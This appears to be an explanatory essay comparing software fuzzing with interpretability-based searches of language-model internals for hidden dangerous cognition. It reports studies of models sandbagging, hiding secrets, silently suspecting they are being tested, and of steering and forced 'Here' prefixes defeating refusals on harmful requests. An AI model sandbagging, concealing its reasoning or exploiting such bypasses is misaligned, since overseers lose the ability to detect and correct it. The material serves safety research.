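# Where the fuzzing analogy breaks down for searching the internals of learned models

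## How fuzzing works and what it means to search a model's internals

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a tool called a fuzzer generates a very large number of inputs, many of them malformed, runs a program on each one and checks for failures. The tester does not have to specify which bugs to look for. According to the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system, fuzzers have found tens of thousands of bugs.

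Some AI safety researchers look inside neural networks for signs of problems that nobody thought to test for. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and these researchers inspect or alter the intermediate numbers. They mostly worry about dangerous cognition, which is an internal state or process with a harmful meaning, such as an intention to deceive, whether or not it shows in what the model writes. We can call this activity "internal search". Its aims resemble those of fuzzing, but its procedures are quite different, and how far the comparison holds depends on the details of those procedures.

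### The fuzzing loop

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount that one of them was working over a telephone line during a storm when line noise added stray characters to his commands and crashed basic Unix programs. They then deliberately fed random characters to 88 utilities, and between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities tested on each system crashed or hung.

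Classic fuzzing of this kind uses no model of how the program should behave, as UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* explains. A program passes unless it crashes or hangs, even if its response makes no sense.

Purely random input, though, often fails a program's early checks. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that proceeds only if a 32-bit input equals 42. A random guess passes that check about once in four billion tries. Likewise, an MP3 player will reject almost every random file before its deeper code runs.

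Coverage-guided fuzzers address this with two additions. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, known as seeds, and the fuzzer makes small changes to them instead of generating inputs from scratch. The fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input runs, called its coverage, and uses that to choose what to change next.

In this invented example, a program reads short files. The first byte must be the letter M. The second gives the kind of record: 1 for a number, 2 for text. The third is a length field, which gives the number of bytes of text that follow, and the content comes after it. For a text record, the program sets aside 16 bytes of memory and copies in as many bytes as the length field specifies. The programmer forgot to check that they fit. For a number record, the program ignores the length field. The program has five pieces of code: A (read the header), B (reject the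 file), C (print a number), D (copy the text) and E (finish).

1. The tester compiles the program with a special compiler, which adds a few instructions at each branch to record which piece of code ran after which. The tester also supplies a seed, the four bytes M, 1, 1, 7, which make a valid number record. On this file the program goes from A to C to E.
2. The fuzzer changes the seed. In AFL++, a popular open-source fuzzer, the simplest changes flip a few bits, add or subtract a number up to 35, or overwrite a byte with a value that the developers think likely to trigger bugs. The course chapter *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026) lists −1, 0 and 127 among these values.
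3. The fuzzer runs the program on each changed file and compares the transitions with those of all earlier runs. Changing the 7 to an 8 gives A to C to E again, so the fuzzer discards the file. Changing the M to an N gives A to B, which is new, so that file goes into the queue although it leads nowhere. Adding 1 to the second byte turns the record into text, and the program goes from A to D to E. This is new as well, and the fuzzer keeps the file. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since one byte of text fits easily into 16.
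4. The fuzzer now changes the files in the queue. At some point it takes the text record and writes −1 into the length field. The copying instruction cannot take a negative size and treats −1 as an enormous positive one. It runs past the end of the memory that the program may use, and the operating system stops the program with a fatal signal.
5. The fuzzer saves the bytes M, 2, −1, 7 as a triggering input and carries on. Anyone who runs the program on them again should see the same crash.

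The fuzzer succeeded without any information about length fields. Writing −1 into the third byte of the original seed would have had no effect, because number records ignore that byte. The fuzzer had to reach the text branch first, and it kept a harmless-looking file only because it exercised new code.

Coverage feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program checks four bytes in order and stops at the first wrong one. Guessing all four at once takes about four billion tries (256⁴). A fuzzer that keeps every file that gets one check further needs at most 1,024 (4 × 256) if it works through the values of each byte in turn. Plain coverage guidance does not help if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, because there is no partial progress to record. AFL++'s *Technical Details* gives figures for GNU patch, which applies edits to files. The starting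 file exercised 163 transitions between pieces of code. Blind changes brought the total to 265, and AFL's full feedback brought it to 2,597 over a comparable number of runs.

The fuzzer also depends on the fatal signal. Testers call whatever decides that a run has failed an oracle, and for most fuzzers the oracle is a crash. If the fuzzer had written 127 into the length field, the program might have overwritten neighbouring data and finished normally. Testers therefore often add sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program when they detect a memory error that would otherwise go unnoticed.

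The loop has no natural end. AFL++ runs until somebody stops it, and for a complex program that may be after days or weeks.

### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is also a program, but its developers design the training process and the network learns the mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases the developers do not understand those mechanisms.

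Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while the model runs. When someone types a prompt, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These lists pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens. Each layer uses its own weights to combine a token's list with the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate lists are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

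A model's weights are roughly like a program's code, and its activations are roughly like the contents of memory during a run. The analogy is loose because a program variable has a name chosen to tell people what it holds, while an activation is one unnamed number among thousands. Examining these numbers one at a time doesn't help much, since single neurons tend to respond to several different kinds of thing. Researchers therefore usually work with directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers in a list of activations. How far the list lies along a direction may track a property, such as whether the text is in French, even when no single number does.

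### Reading the activations

The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier for one property. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects some texts in which the model deceives and some in which it is honest, runs the model on both, and records the activations *h* at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w · h + b* is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones. Once the probe is fitted, scoring a new text takes almost no compute.

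Before training a probe, someone has to think of a property and find good examples of it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish methods that start from a concept and look for where it is in the network from methods that start from the network's parts and try to work out what each one does. Probes belong to the first group. A deception probe is closer to an ordinary test for a known bug than to a fuzzer, so in an internal search it is more useful for following up a suspicion than for finding something new to suspect.

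Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to take activations apart and put them back together. It learns a dictionary of directions *d₁*, *d₂* and so on, usually many thousands of them, and has to rebuild each activation as a sum,

*h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …*,

in which nearly all the amounts *a* are zero. The hope is that each direction, or feature, will then stand for one recognisable thing. Names come afterwards. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual procedure, a person or another model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and notes what they have in common. An auditor can go through such a list and find something that nobody had asked about. The method has its own troubles: Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders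 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that the dictionary can have gaps in unpredictable places and that naming the features is sometimes difficult.

Some newer tools put activations into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls them activation verbalisers. One is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations and a plain-English question as input and answers the question. The tests in *Activation Oracles* (2025) included recovering a secret word from a model that had learned to hide it.

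Unlike an activation oracle, the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic doesn't need a question. One copy of the model writes a short text about an activation. A second copy receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary passages, but the explanations still contain made-up details.

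Not needing a question seems to be a modest advantage in an open-ended search. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares a natural language autoencoder with an activation oracle that received one generic request instead of a question written for the task. Monitors that read the oracle's answers were somewhat worse at picking out the true account of an activation than monitors that read the autoencoder's text.

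Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a problem that this kind of reading helped explain. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The idea that the user was not a native English speaker appeared repeatedly in the explanations, well before the model produced a word of the other language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. It is unlikely that anyone would have built a probe for that beforehand.

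### Disturbing the activations

The other approach is to interfere with the model and observe how its output changes. In noise injection, the researcher picks a layer, adds a list of random numbers *ε*, scaled to a chosen size, to its activations *h*, and lets the remaining layers run as usual on *h + ε*. Researchers also add noise to the weights, which changes the calculation itself rather than its intermediate results. Either way, they repeat this with many random draws and compare the answers with those of the undisturbed model. One reason to try this is that concealing information may require a more precise arrangement of the numbers than revealing it, so random noise will sometimes bring out information that would normally stay hidden. The noise must be sized carefully, because too little changes nothing and too much produces gibberish.

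Adding a steering vector changes *h* to *h + αv*, where *v* is a chosen direction and *α* sets the strength. A common way to obtain *v* is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtract one average from the other.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a steering vector by editing a text explanation of a model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot. The explanation of the activations at the end of that line suggested that the model was going to rhyme on "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to describe a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations at that point. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

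That experiment targeted a behaviour chosen in advance, but steering can also be used to search for behaviours nobody has specified. For instance, an algorithm can look for fixed-size additions to a model's activations that change its later layers as much as possible, and a person can then read the resulting answers to see what behaviours appear.

### Why the comparison appeals

Some researchers already use the word "fuzzing" for noise injection on language models. Both techniques put a system through a wide range of situations in the hope that something surprising will happen. They differ in what they vary: a software fuzzer mostly changes what goes into the program, whereas noise injection changes what is inside the model. (Confusingly, "fuzzing" is also the name of a method for scoring explanations of features, in which a judge has to tell whether the highlighted words in a text are the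 ones that activated the feature.)

Fuzzing's broader appeal is that it finds faults that no specification describes. Miller and colleagues did not need a description of what each of the 88 utilities they tested was supposed to do. Someone auditing a model has no such description either, and may lack the concepts to write one. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect. They use examples like this to argue for methods that can uncover "previously unknown concepts and mechanisms". An auditor who checks only for familiar dangers could miss a problem that involves such a concept or mechanism.

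Researchers also have less reason than before to rely on what models write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's researchers have become more concerned that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while writing code. In that test, 16% of the explanations of the model's internals showed signs that the model thought it was being tested, though it never wrote this. In ordinary conversations, the figure was below 1%.

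This is a good case for searching inside models without a fixed list, but a weaker case for expecting the search to work as well as fuzzing does. A fuzzer needs no list of bugs, but it does rely on the rule that a program should not crash, which holds for nearly every program. A model with an intention to deceive still runs to the end and prints a fluent answer, so this rule would not catch it. The other steps of a fuzzing campaign also depend on things that may not be available when searching a model.

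| Step | What a fuzzer relies on | The question for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to vary | The program's input | Should the searcher vary prompts, or activations and weights? |
| Choose how to vary it | Small changes to valid files | How large should a disturbance be, and in which direction? |
| Recognise a find | A crash | What marks a state as dangerous if the model keeps running? |
| Confirm it | Running the saved input again | What would show that a state means what it seems to mean? |
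| Test the tool | Programs with known bugs | Do planted flaws resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training? |
| Decide when to stop | Coverage, and the time since the last find | What would count as having searched most of a model? |
| Search again after changes | Saved inputs, run on the new version | Has retraining removed the problem, or only the signs of it? |

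## Choosing whether to vary inputs or internal states

A fuzzer normally varies a program's input, so every crash it reports comes with an input that triggers it. That input proves that the crash, and the contents of memory just before it, can occur in real use.

Someone searching a language model can vary the prompt and read the resulting activations, or change the activations directly with a steering vector or random noise. Changing them directly can produce many more states, including ones that no known prompt produces. Some of these states may be unreachable, meaning that no real input would produce them. If a model behaves badly only in unreachable states, people who use it through text may never be at risk.

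### Reading activations and altering them

A researcher who only reads activations knows the model can reach them, because the model computed them from a prompt the researcher has. When Anthropic's researchers investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, each explanation they read came from activations the model had computed on a real prompt. A probe or a verbaliser may still misdescribe those activations.

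Reading activations can only reveal what the tested prompts trigger. If activations related to deceiving someone appear only on a very unusual input, and nobody tries that input, reading will miss them. Altering the activations might bring out the deceptive behaviour anyway, but the searcher would still have no prompt that leads to it.

### Why a steered state matches no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always puts a model into a state that no prompt reproduces exactly. Intuitively, this is because a prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of prompts is countable, meaning that all prompts could in principle be listed one after another. Activations are lists of real numbers, which can't be listed this way. The states that prompts produce are therefore only a countable set of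 points in a continuous space, like the whole numbers on a number line. If you start at a whole number and add a random real number, the chance of landing exactly on another whole number is zero.

To state this precisely, fix one layer of the model. Let *hᵢ(s)* be the activations at token *i* of prompt *s*, and let *h̃ᵢ(s)* be the activations at the same place when the researcher adds a steering vector *v* at every token. (The steered activations at earlier tokens feed into the later ones.) Mishra and colleagues prove three results about a different prompt *s′* and any token *k* in it:

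- **Random vectors.** If the weights and *v* both come from continuous random distributions, such as the bell curve, then *P(h̃ᵢ(s) = hₖ(s′)) = 0*.
- **Difference vectors.** The probability is still zero when *v* is a difference between two average activations, the usual kind of steering vector.
- **Vectors chosen to cause a match.** A researcher can pick *v* so that *h̃ᵢ(s) = hₖ(s′)* at one token. The two sequences then almost surely separate at the next token: *P(h̃ᵢ₊₁(s) = hₖ₊₁(s′)) = 0*.

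The proofs all treat the squared distance between the steered state and the natural one as a function of the model's weights. For common network designs this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single setting of the weights with a nonzero distance rules out the first possibility, and Mishra and colleagues construct one by hand for each case. This shows that the chance of a match is zero for any one pair of prompts. There are only countably many prompts, and a countable sum of zeros is zero, so the chance that any prompt matches is also zero.

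The random weights in these results are a model's weights before training. To extend the results to trained models, Mishra and colleagues rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely give different activations and that this remains true after a finite number of training steps.

They also tested three small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They steered each model with either a vector that stops it from refusing harmful requests or one that gives it an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each vector. They then used an algorithm called SipIt to try to recover a prompt from the activations. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the activations, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from natural activations in all three models,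 but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried adding up to 64 examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before the request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, just as it did under steering, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones.

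### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems are about exact matches, which a searcher rarely needs. Adding a vector a billion times smaller than a normal steering vector would almost certainly leave the model's output unchanged, yet the new state would be just as unreachable in the theorems' sense. So the fact that a state is unreachable in this sense is very weak evidence that it is strange.

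Knowing that reachable states are countable doesn't tell us how far a given state is from the nearest one. Fractions are countable, like whole numbers, but there is a fraction as close as you like to any point on the number line. Reachable states could be spread thinly, like whole numbers, or packed closely, more like fractions with a large denominator. Mishra and colleagues leave this question for future work.

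In practice, a reachable state only needs to be close enough to the steered one to give the same output. Suppose the model's preferred next token at the steered state scores at least *m* higher than any other, and moving the activations by a distance *δ* changes no token's score by more than *Lδ*. Then every state closer than *m*/(2*L*) to the steered one has the same preferred token. The searcher needs a prompt that produces any state in that region, which is much easier than matching the steered state exactly.

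Rounding weakens the counting argument further. Computers store each activation with limited precision, so a list of 2,000 16-bit numbers can take only about 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 2,000 tokens, which is more than the number of possible lists. Counting alone therefore can't rule out that some prompt produces a given steered state, though it doesn't show that one does. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover rounding. They repeated the experiments on a Llama model compressed to 4-bit numbers and got similar results.

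The experiments are more informative than the theorems. When SipIt picked the closest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, it nearly always returned the original prompt, even with strong steering. Running the model on that prompt produced the unsteered answer, so the nearest reachable state SipIt could find was not close enough to share the steered behaviour. This is decent evidence that steering put these models in unusual internal states, although it comes from small models and a narrow set of candidate prompts.

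An internal state that no input can produce may still lead to behaviour that some input can produce. Mishra and colleagues demonstrated this with a very simple attack that forced the model's reply to begin with "Here". They ran it on 572 harmful requests and counted any reply without the usual refusal phrases as a success, which is a generous test.

| Model | No attack | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
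|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

In the first six models, steering revealed a weakness that text alone could also exploit. Someone who dismissed the steering result because no prompt reproduces the steered state would have missed this. Developers had trained the last model to behave well even when someone disturbs its activations. The "Here" attack never worked on it, but steering worked 91% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report the two kinds of weakness separately. Both matter for a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can alter its activations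 as well as its prompts.

### Staying near natural states

Steering can produce strange internal states, and one response is to steer more carefully. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary steering with steering that follows the shape of a model's natural activations.

One of their tasks used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They ran Llama 3.1 8B on many of these and averaged the activations for each answer, which gave one point for each day of the week. The seven points lie in order around a loop. They fitted a smooth curve through the points and called it the activation manifold. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions.) They moved the model's activations from one day to another in two ways. Linear steering follows the straight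 line *(1 − t)h₀ + th₁*, where *h₀* and *h₁* are the two endpoints and *t* runs from 0 to 1. Manifold steering follows the curve.

The model's answer changed smoothly along the curve, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of some straight paths in these experiments, unrelated tokens were more probable than any sensible answer.

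To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's natural output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* as *−log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)*, which is zero when the two are identical. The total for weekdays was 0.93 with linear steering and 0.34 with manifold steering, and the totals for questions about people's ages were 13.49 and 5.21. Across their four tasks, manifold steering kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones.

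In one experiment, researchers used a small video model that predicts the next frame of a simulation in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. When they moved the activations in a straight line from one car position to another, the predicted frames showed a blurred car or one in an ambiguous place. When they followed the curve, the frames showed the car driving up the hill. A searcher who tried only the straight line might have reported the blurred car as a fault in the model, when the search method had caused it.

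This makes manifold steering a useful way to reduce false alarms, but it still doesn't supply a prompt. The points between Monday and Tuesday on the curve come from a fitted formula, and perhaps no prompt produces them. The method also requires a lot of prior knowledge. Wurgaft and colleagues knew which days were neighbours and could generate clean examples of each. They say nobody has yet tested the approach on refusal or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). An open-ended search is harder still, because the searcher doesn't know which concept to fit a curve to.

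Keeping internal states close to natural ones also makes it harder to find anything new. A curve fitted to activations from ordinary prompts shows where ordinary activations lie. A state far from the curve may be one that no prompt produces, or one produced only by a very rare prompt, which is the kind a searcher most wants to know about.

### Events too rare to find by trying inputs

The best argument for working with internal states is that input search can fail completely when the triggering inputs are rare enough. Researchers have studied this with a simple kind of event, in which a language model gives the highest next-token probability to a particular token that very few inputs make the top choice.

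Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and ran each model on about four billion samples of each kind to find the true probabilities. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary random sampling would nearly always produce no target tokens.

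Two of the methods search for inputs using importance sampling. They draw from an altered distribution *q* that favours promising inputs, then correct for the bias by weighting each hit by *p(x)/q(x)*, where *p* is the original distribution. For example, if *q* makes certain inputs 10,000 times likelier and 1% of the samples are hits among those inputs, the estimate is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. Like a fuzzer, these methods also produce actual triggering inputs.

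Their main alternative extrapolates from the model's final activations on 65,536 random inputs. It splits each list of activations into two parts, *a* and *b*, where *a* lies along a direction that favours the target token and *b* is everything else. It then combines every *a* with every *b* to make about 4.3 billion artificial lists. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that *a* and *b* are independent. If they aren't, some combinations will be ones that no input produces, which is the reachability problem again.

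Input search did better than extrapolation in these tests, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still argued that extrapolation was worth developing because input search has to fail in some cases. They gave the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy. If we treat the output as random, the probability is one in 2²⁵⁶. Fuzzers face a milder version of this problem when a program compares several bytes in a single step.

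In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and targets but got a different ranking. The input-search methods often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know. Parulekar and Liu instead scored the raw estimates, using a measure that gives zero a large but finite penalty. They also fixed a bug in the extrapolation code. On the one-layer model, the average loss was 225 and 456 for the two input-search methods and 67 for extrapolation. Their new method, which also works with activations, had a loss of 17.

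Which method does best depends on the penalty. On the two-layer model, the new method was only slightly ahead of extrapolation, at 51 against 54 (lower is better). When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, extrapolation came first on all three models because it tends to guess too high. An auditor worried about catastrophes might well prefer a method that errs in that direction.

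#### Splitting a rare event into stages

The new method adapts an older technique called adaptive multilevel splitting. It replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. First, give each list of activations *u* a score *s(u)*: the model's score for the target token minus its highest score for any other token. The rare event happens when *s(u)* reaches zero. The procedure is then as follows:

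1. Take 2,000 lists of activations from ordinary inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold *L₁* that about 40% of the lists pass. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy in many small random steps, and reject any step that would take it below the threshold. The copies spread out over the region above *L₁*.
4. Set a higher threshold *L₂* that about 40% of the new lists pass, and continue until the threshold reaches zero.

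The probability of the rare event is the product of the shares that survived:

*P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₙ)*.

For example, if 40% survive each of 22 stages and 57% survive the last one, the estimate is 0.4²² × 0.57, or about one in a billion, even though no stage involves anything rarer than a 40% chance. If you drew 46,000 lists directly (2,000 for each of the 23 stages), you would expect about 0.00005 hits. But the random steps add so much computation that the method took 300 to 400 times as long as extrapolation.

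Step 3 is the weak point because moving the copies realistically requires a description of which activations are ordinary, and Parulekar and Liu had to fit one. They used Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, and treated the coordinates as independent after rescaling them. The final product therefore estimates the probability of the event under the fitted distribution. It equals the probability for real inputs only if the fit is good far out in the tails, where there is hardly any data.

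Small errors also multiply across stages. If a poor fit makes the survival rate look like 30% instead of 40% at each of 22 stages, the final estimate is about 560 times too low. Parulekar and Liu saw errors of this size. With an ordinary bell curve, their estimates on hexadecimal inputs were at least 1,000 times too low for eleven of twelve target tokens. With the heavy-tailed curve they used by default, this happened for one token, and with even heavier tails, for none. The choice of curve made little difference on the other two kinds of input they checked. They could detect these errors only because they knew the true probabilities.

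Parulekar and Liu note that some of the extreme activations their sampler visits may not correspond to any text, so they recommend checking the results against real inputs. These experiments are also far from a search for dangerous cognition. The models have at most four layers, the inputs are strings of independent random tokens, and the event is a single token specified in advance. Even with an accurate estimate, an auditor would learn only how often to expect a problem they already had in mind.

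### Fuzzing a single function

Software testers also sometimes give up the guarantee that an input to the whole program can trigger the failure they find. A risky function may be so deep in a program that the program's inputs rarely reach it. The tester can then fuzz that function separately, using a small piece of code that calls it directly with generated values.

The file-reading program from the previous section crashes when a text record has a length of −1. The programmer could fix this by making the code that reads the header reject any length below 0 or above 16. A tester who fuzzes the copying function alone could still pass it a length of −1 and make it crash. That crash would be a false alarm, because the rest of the program would never call the function with that value.

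*Reactive Bottom-Up Testing* (Muralee, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues, 2025) presents Griller, a tool designed to filter out crashes that can't happen when the full program runs. Griller first fuzzes a function with arbitrary values. For each crash, it uses symbolic execution, a technique that runs code on symbols instead of specific values, to find the exact conditions that cause it. It then works back through the function's callers, checking whether they could create those conditions. If the conditions can still be met at the program's entry point, Griller reports the crash.

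In their worked example, the function stores data in a table, and fuzzing it alone produces four crashes:

- The function crashes if it receives an empty address for the table entry. Every caller passes the address of a real entry, so this cannot happen.
- It crashes if the data buffer is missing, or if the buffer is shorter than the stated size. The immediate caller would allow both of these crashes, but the function one level further up always supplies a real buffer that is long enough.
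- It crashes if it copies more data than the table entry has room for. One caller always copies three bytes, even when the entry has room for only one or two. This is a real bug.

One crash in four survives. In a test, Griller found 28 of 48 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects. It also found six new ones in real programs, and the developers have confirmed and fixed four of them.

Muralee and colleagues argue for checking reachability after a crash instead of restricting the search to realistic values from the start. Building realistic values takes a lot of work, which is wasted if the function has no bugs. A function that survives unrestricted testing has also handled a wider range of values than the program could ever give it, so the tester can be more confident that it is safe.

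Both arguments carry over to models fairly well. A searcher can alter activations freely, treat any alarming behaviour as a lead, and then look for a prompt that produces the same behaviour, whether or not it produces the same internal state. If the searcher finds one, that prompt is the triggering input, and it no longer matters whether any prompt can reach the altered state. If a model behaves well under a wide range of altered activations, that also gives some reassurance about how it will respond to prompts, provided the altered states include the kinds that unusual prompts would cause.

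When the search for an input fails, Griller can often show that the crash is impossible, because the conditions for it contradict the conditions under which the program calls the function. But nobody can rule out a prompt in this way for a large language model. Perhaps no text can make the Llama model with latent adversarial training comply with the harmful requests it answered under steering, or perhaps a cleverer prompt than "Here" would.

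## Adding random noise to activations and weights

Noise injection, which adds random numbers to a model's activations or weights, is the most literal way to apply fuzzing to a model's internals. Unlike steering, it doesn't require choosing a direction first.

Almost no noised state matches one that a prompt produces, so a searcher who gets a revealing answer must still look for an input that triggers it. Most experiments have tested the simpler question of whether noise reveals anything hidden at all. Researchers have tried it on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on a test to appear less capable, and on secrets such as a hidden goal.

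### The procedure and its settings

A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Choose a set of questions. For sandbagging, these are test questions with known answers. For secrets, they might be direct questions about the model's goals.
2. Choose where to add the noise. It can go into the weights or into the activations at one layer. With activations, the researcher can use the same random list at every token or draw a new list each time.
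3. Choose a range of noise sizes. The random numbers usually come from a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation *σ* sets the size.
4. For each size, draw several sets of random numbers and collect the model's answers under each one.
5. Compare these answers with those of the undisturbed model.

The answers are easy to compare when they can be scored. But when the searcher is looking for an unknown secret, a person or another model has to read the answers and notice that one is odd in an interesting way.

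When the noise is too large, the model stops responding to the question. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, show why for a simple kind of network. Under noise of size *σ*, the final activations for an input *x* are *σv + r(x)*, where *v* doesn't depend on the input and *r(x)* stays below a fixed bound however large *σ* becomes. Dividing by *σ* gives *v + r(x)/σ* and doesn't change which output scores highest. As *σ* grows, *r(x)/σ* shrinks towards zero, so the input has less effect on which output scores highest.

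Ren and colleagues studied the effect of heavy noise on image classifiers with a backdoor, meaning that someone had tampered with the training data so that any image with a certain trigger pattern gets the same wrong label. Under heavy noise, the backdoored classifiers' answers were concentrated on that label, while harmless classifiers' answers were more spread out. A searcher could notice this concentration without knowing the trigger, which makes the method similar to fuzzing. But an image classifier picks from a short list of labels, so it gives a valid answer even when badly disturbed, whereas a badly disturbed language model mostly writes gibberish.

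Random noise is also an inefficient way to explore a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose that moving a list of 4,000 activations one unit in a particular direction would make the model output its secret. Random noise typically has only about 1/√4000, or 1.6%, of its length along any given direction. The noise would therefore need to be about 63 units long to move the activations one unit in that direction, and nearly all of it would move them in other directions.

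A coverage-guided fuzzer gets around a similar problem by keeping every file that reaches new code. Basic noise injection starts each draw from the original model, so it doesn't build on earlier draws.

### The fragility hypothesis

Random noise can still work if many different disturbances break the concealment. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, suggested this is true of sandbagging. They expected noise to sometimes disrupt whatever makes the model underperform while leaving its abilities partly intact. They also assumed noise would almost never substantially improve a model that was already doing its best. If both assumptions hold, a large improvement under noise is a sign of sandbagging.

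Noise reveals a hidden answer only if it breaks the model's concealment and leaves its ability intact. If the concealment survives noise of a given size with probability *c*, the ability survives with probability *a*, and the two break independently, the model gives the hidden answer with probability *(1 − c)a*. Light noise might leave *c* = 0.99 and *a* = 1, which gives 1%. Medium noise with *c* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.8 gives 40%. Heavy noise with *c* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.02 gives about 2%. If the ability always breaks before the concealment does, no amount of noise will reveal the answer.

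Long tasks make this harder. If an answer takes 20 steps and each step stays correct under noise 90% of the time, the whole answer stays correct only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Tice and colleagues acknowledge that noise may work less well on harder tests, where the abilities could be more fragile.

### Results on sandbagging

Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights of models from several developers. They raised *σ* from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, because the models became incoherent beyond that, and they did this with five sets of random numbers. They summarised each test with an improvement ratio,

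*φ = m/b*,

where *b* is the accuracy without noise and *m* is the best accuracy at any noise size in any of the five sweeps.

Most of the sandbagging models simply had instructions to do badly. Two were password-locked, which means that researchers had trained them to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every comparison, though by very different amounts:

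| Model | Test | Cause of sandbagging | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | Hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | School maths | Instructions | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | School maths | Instructions | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
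| DeepSeek Math 7B | School maths | Password | 1.00 | 5.00 |

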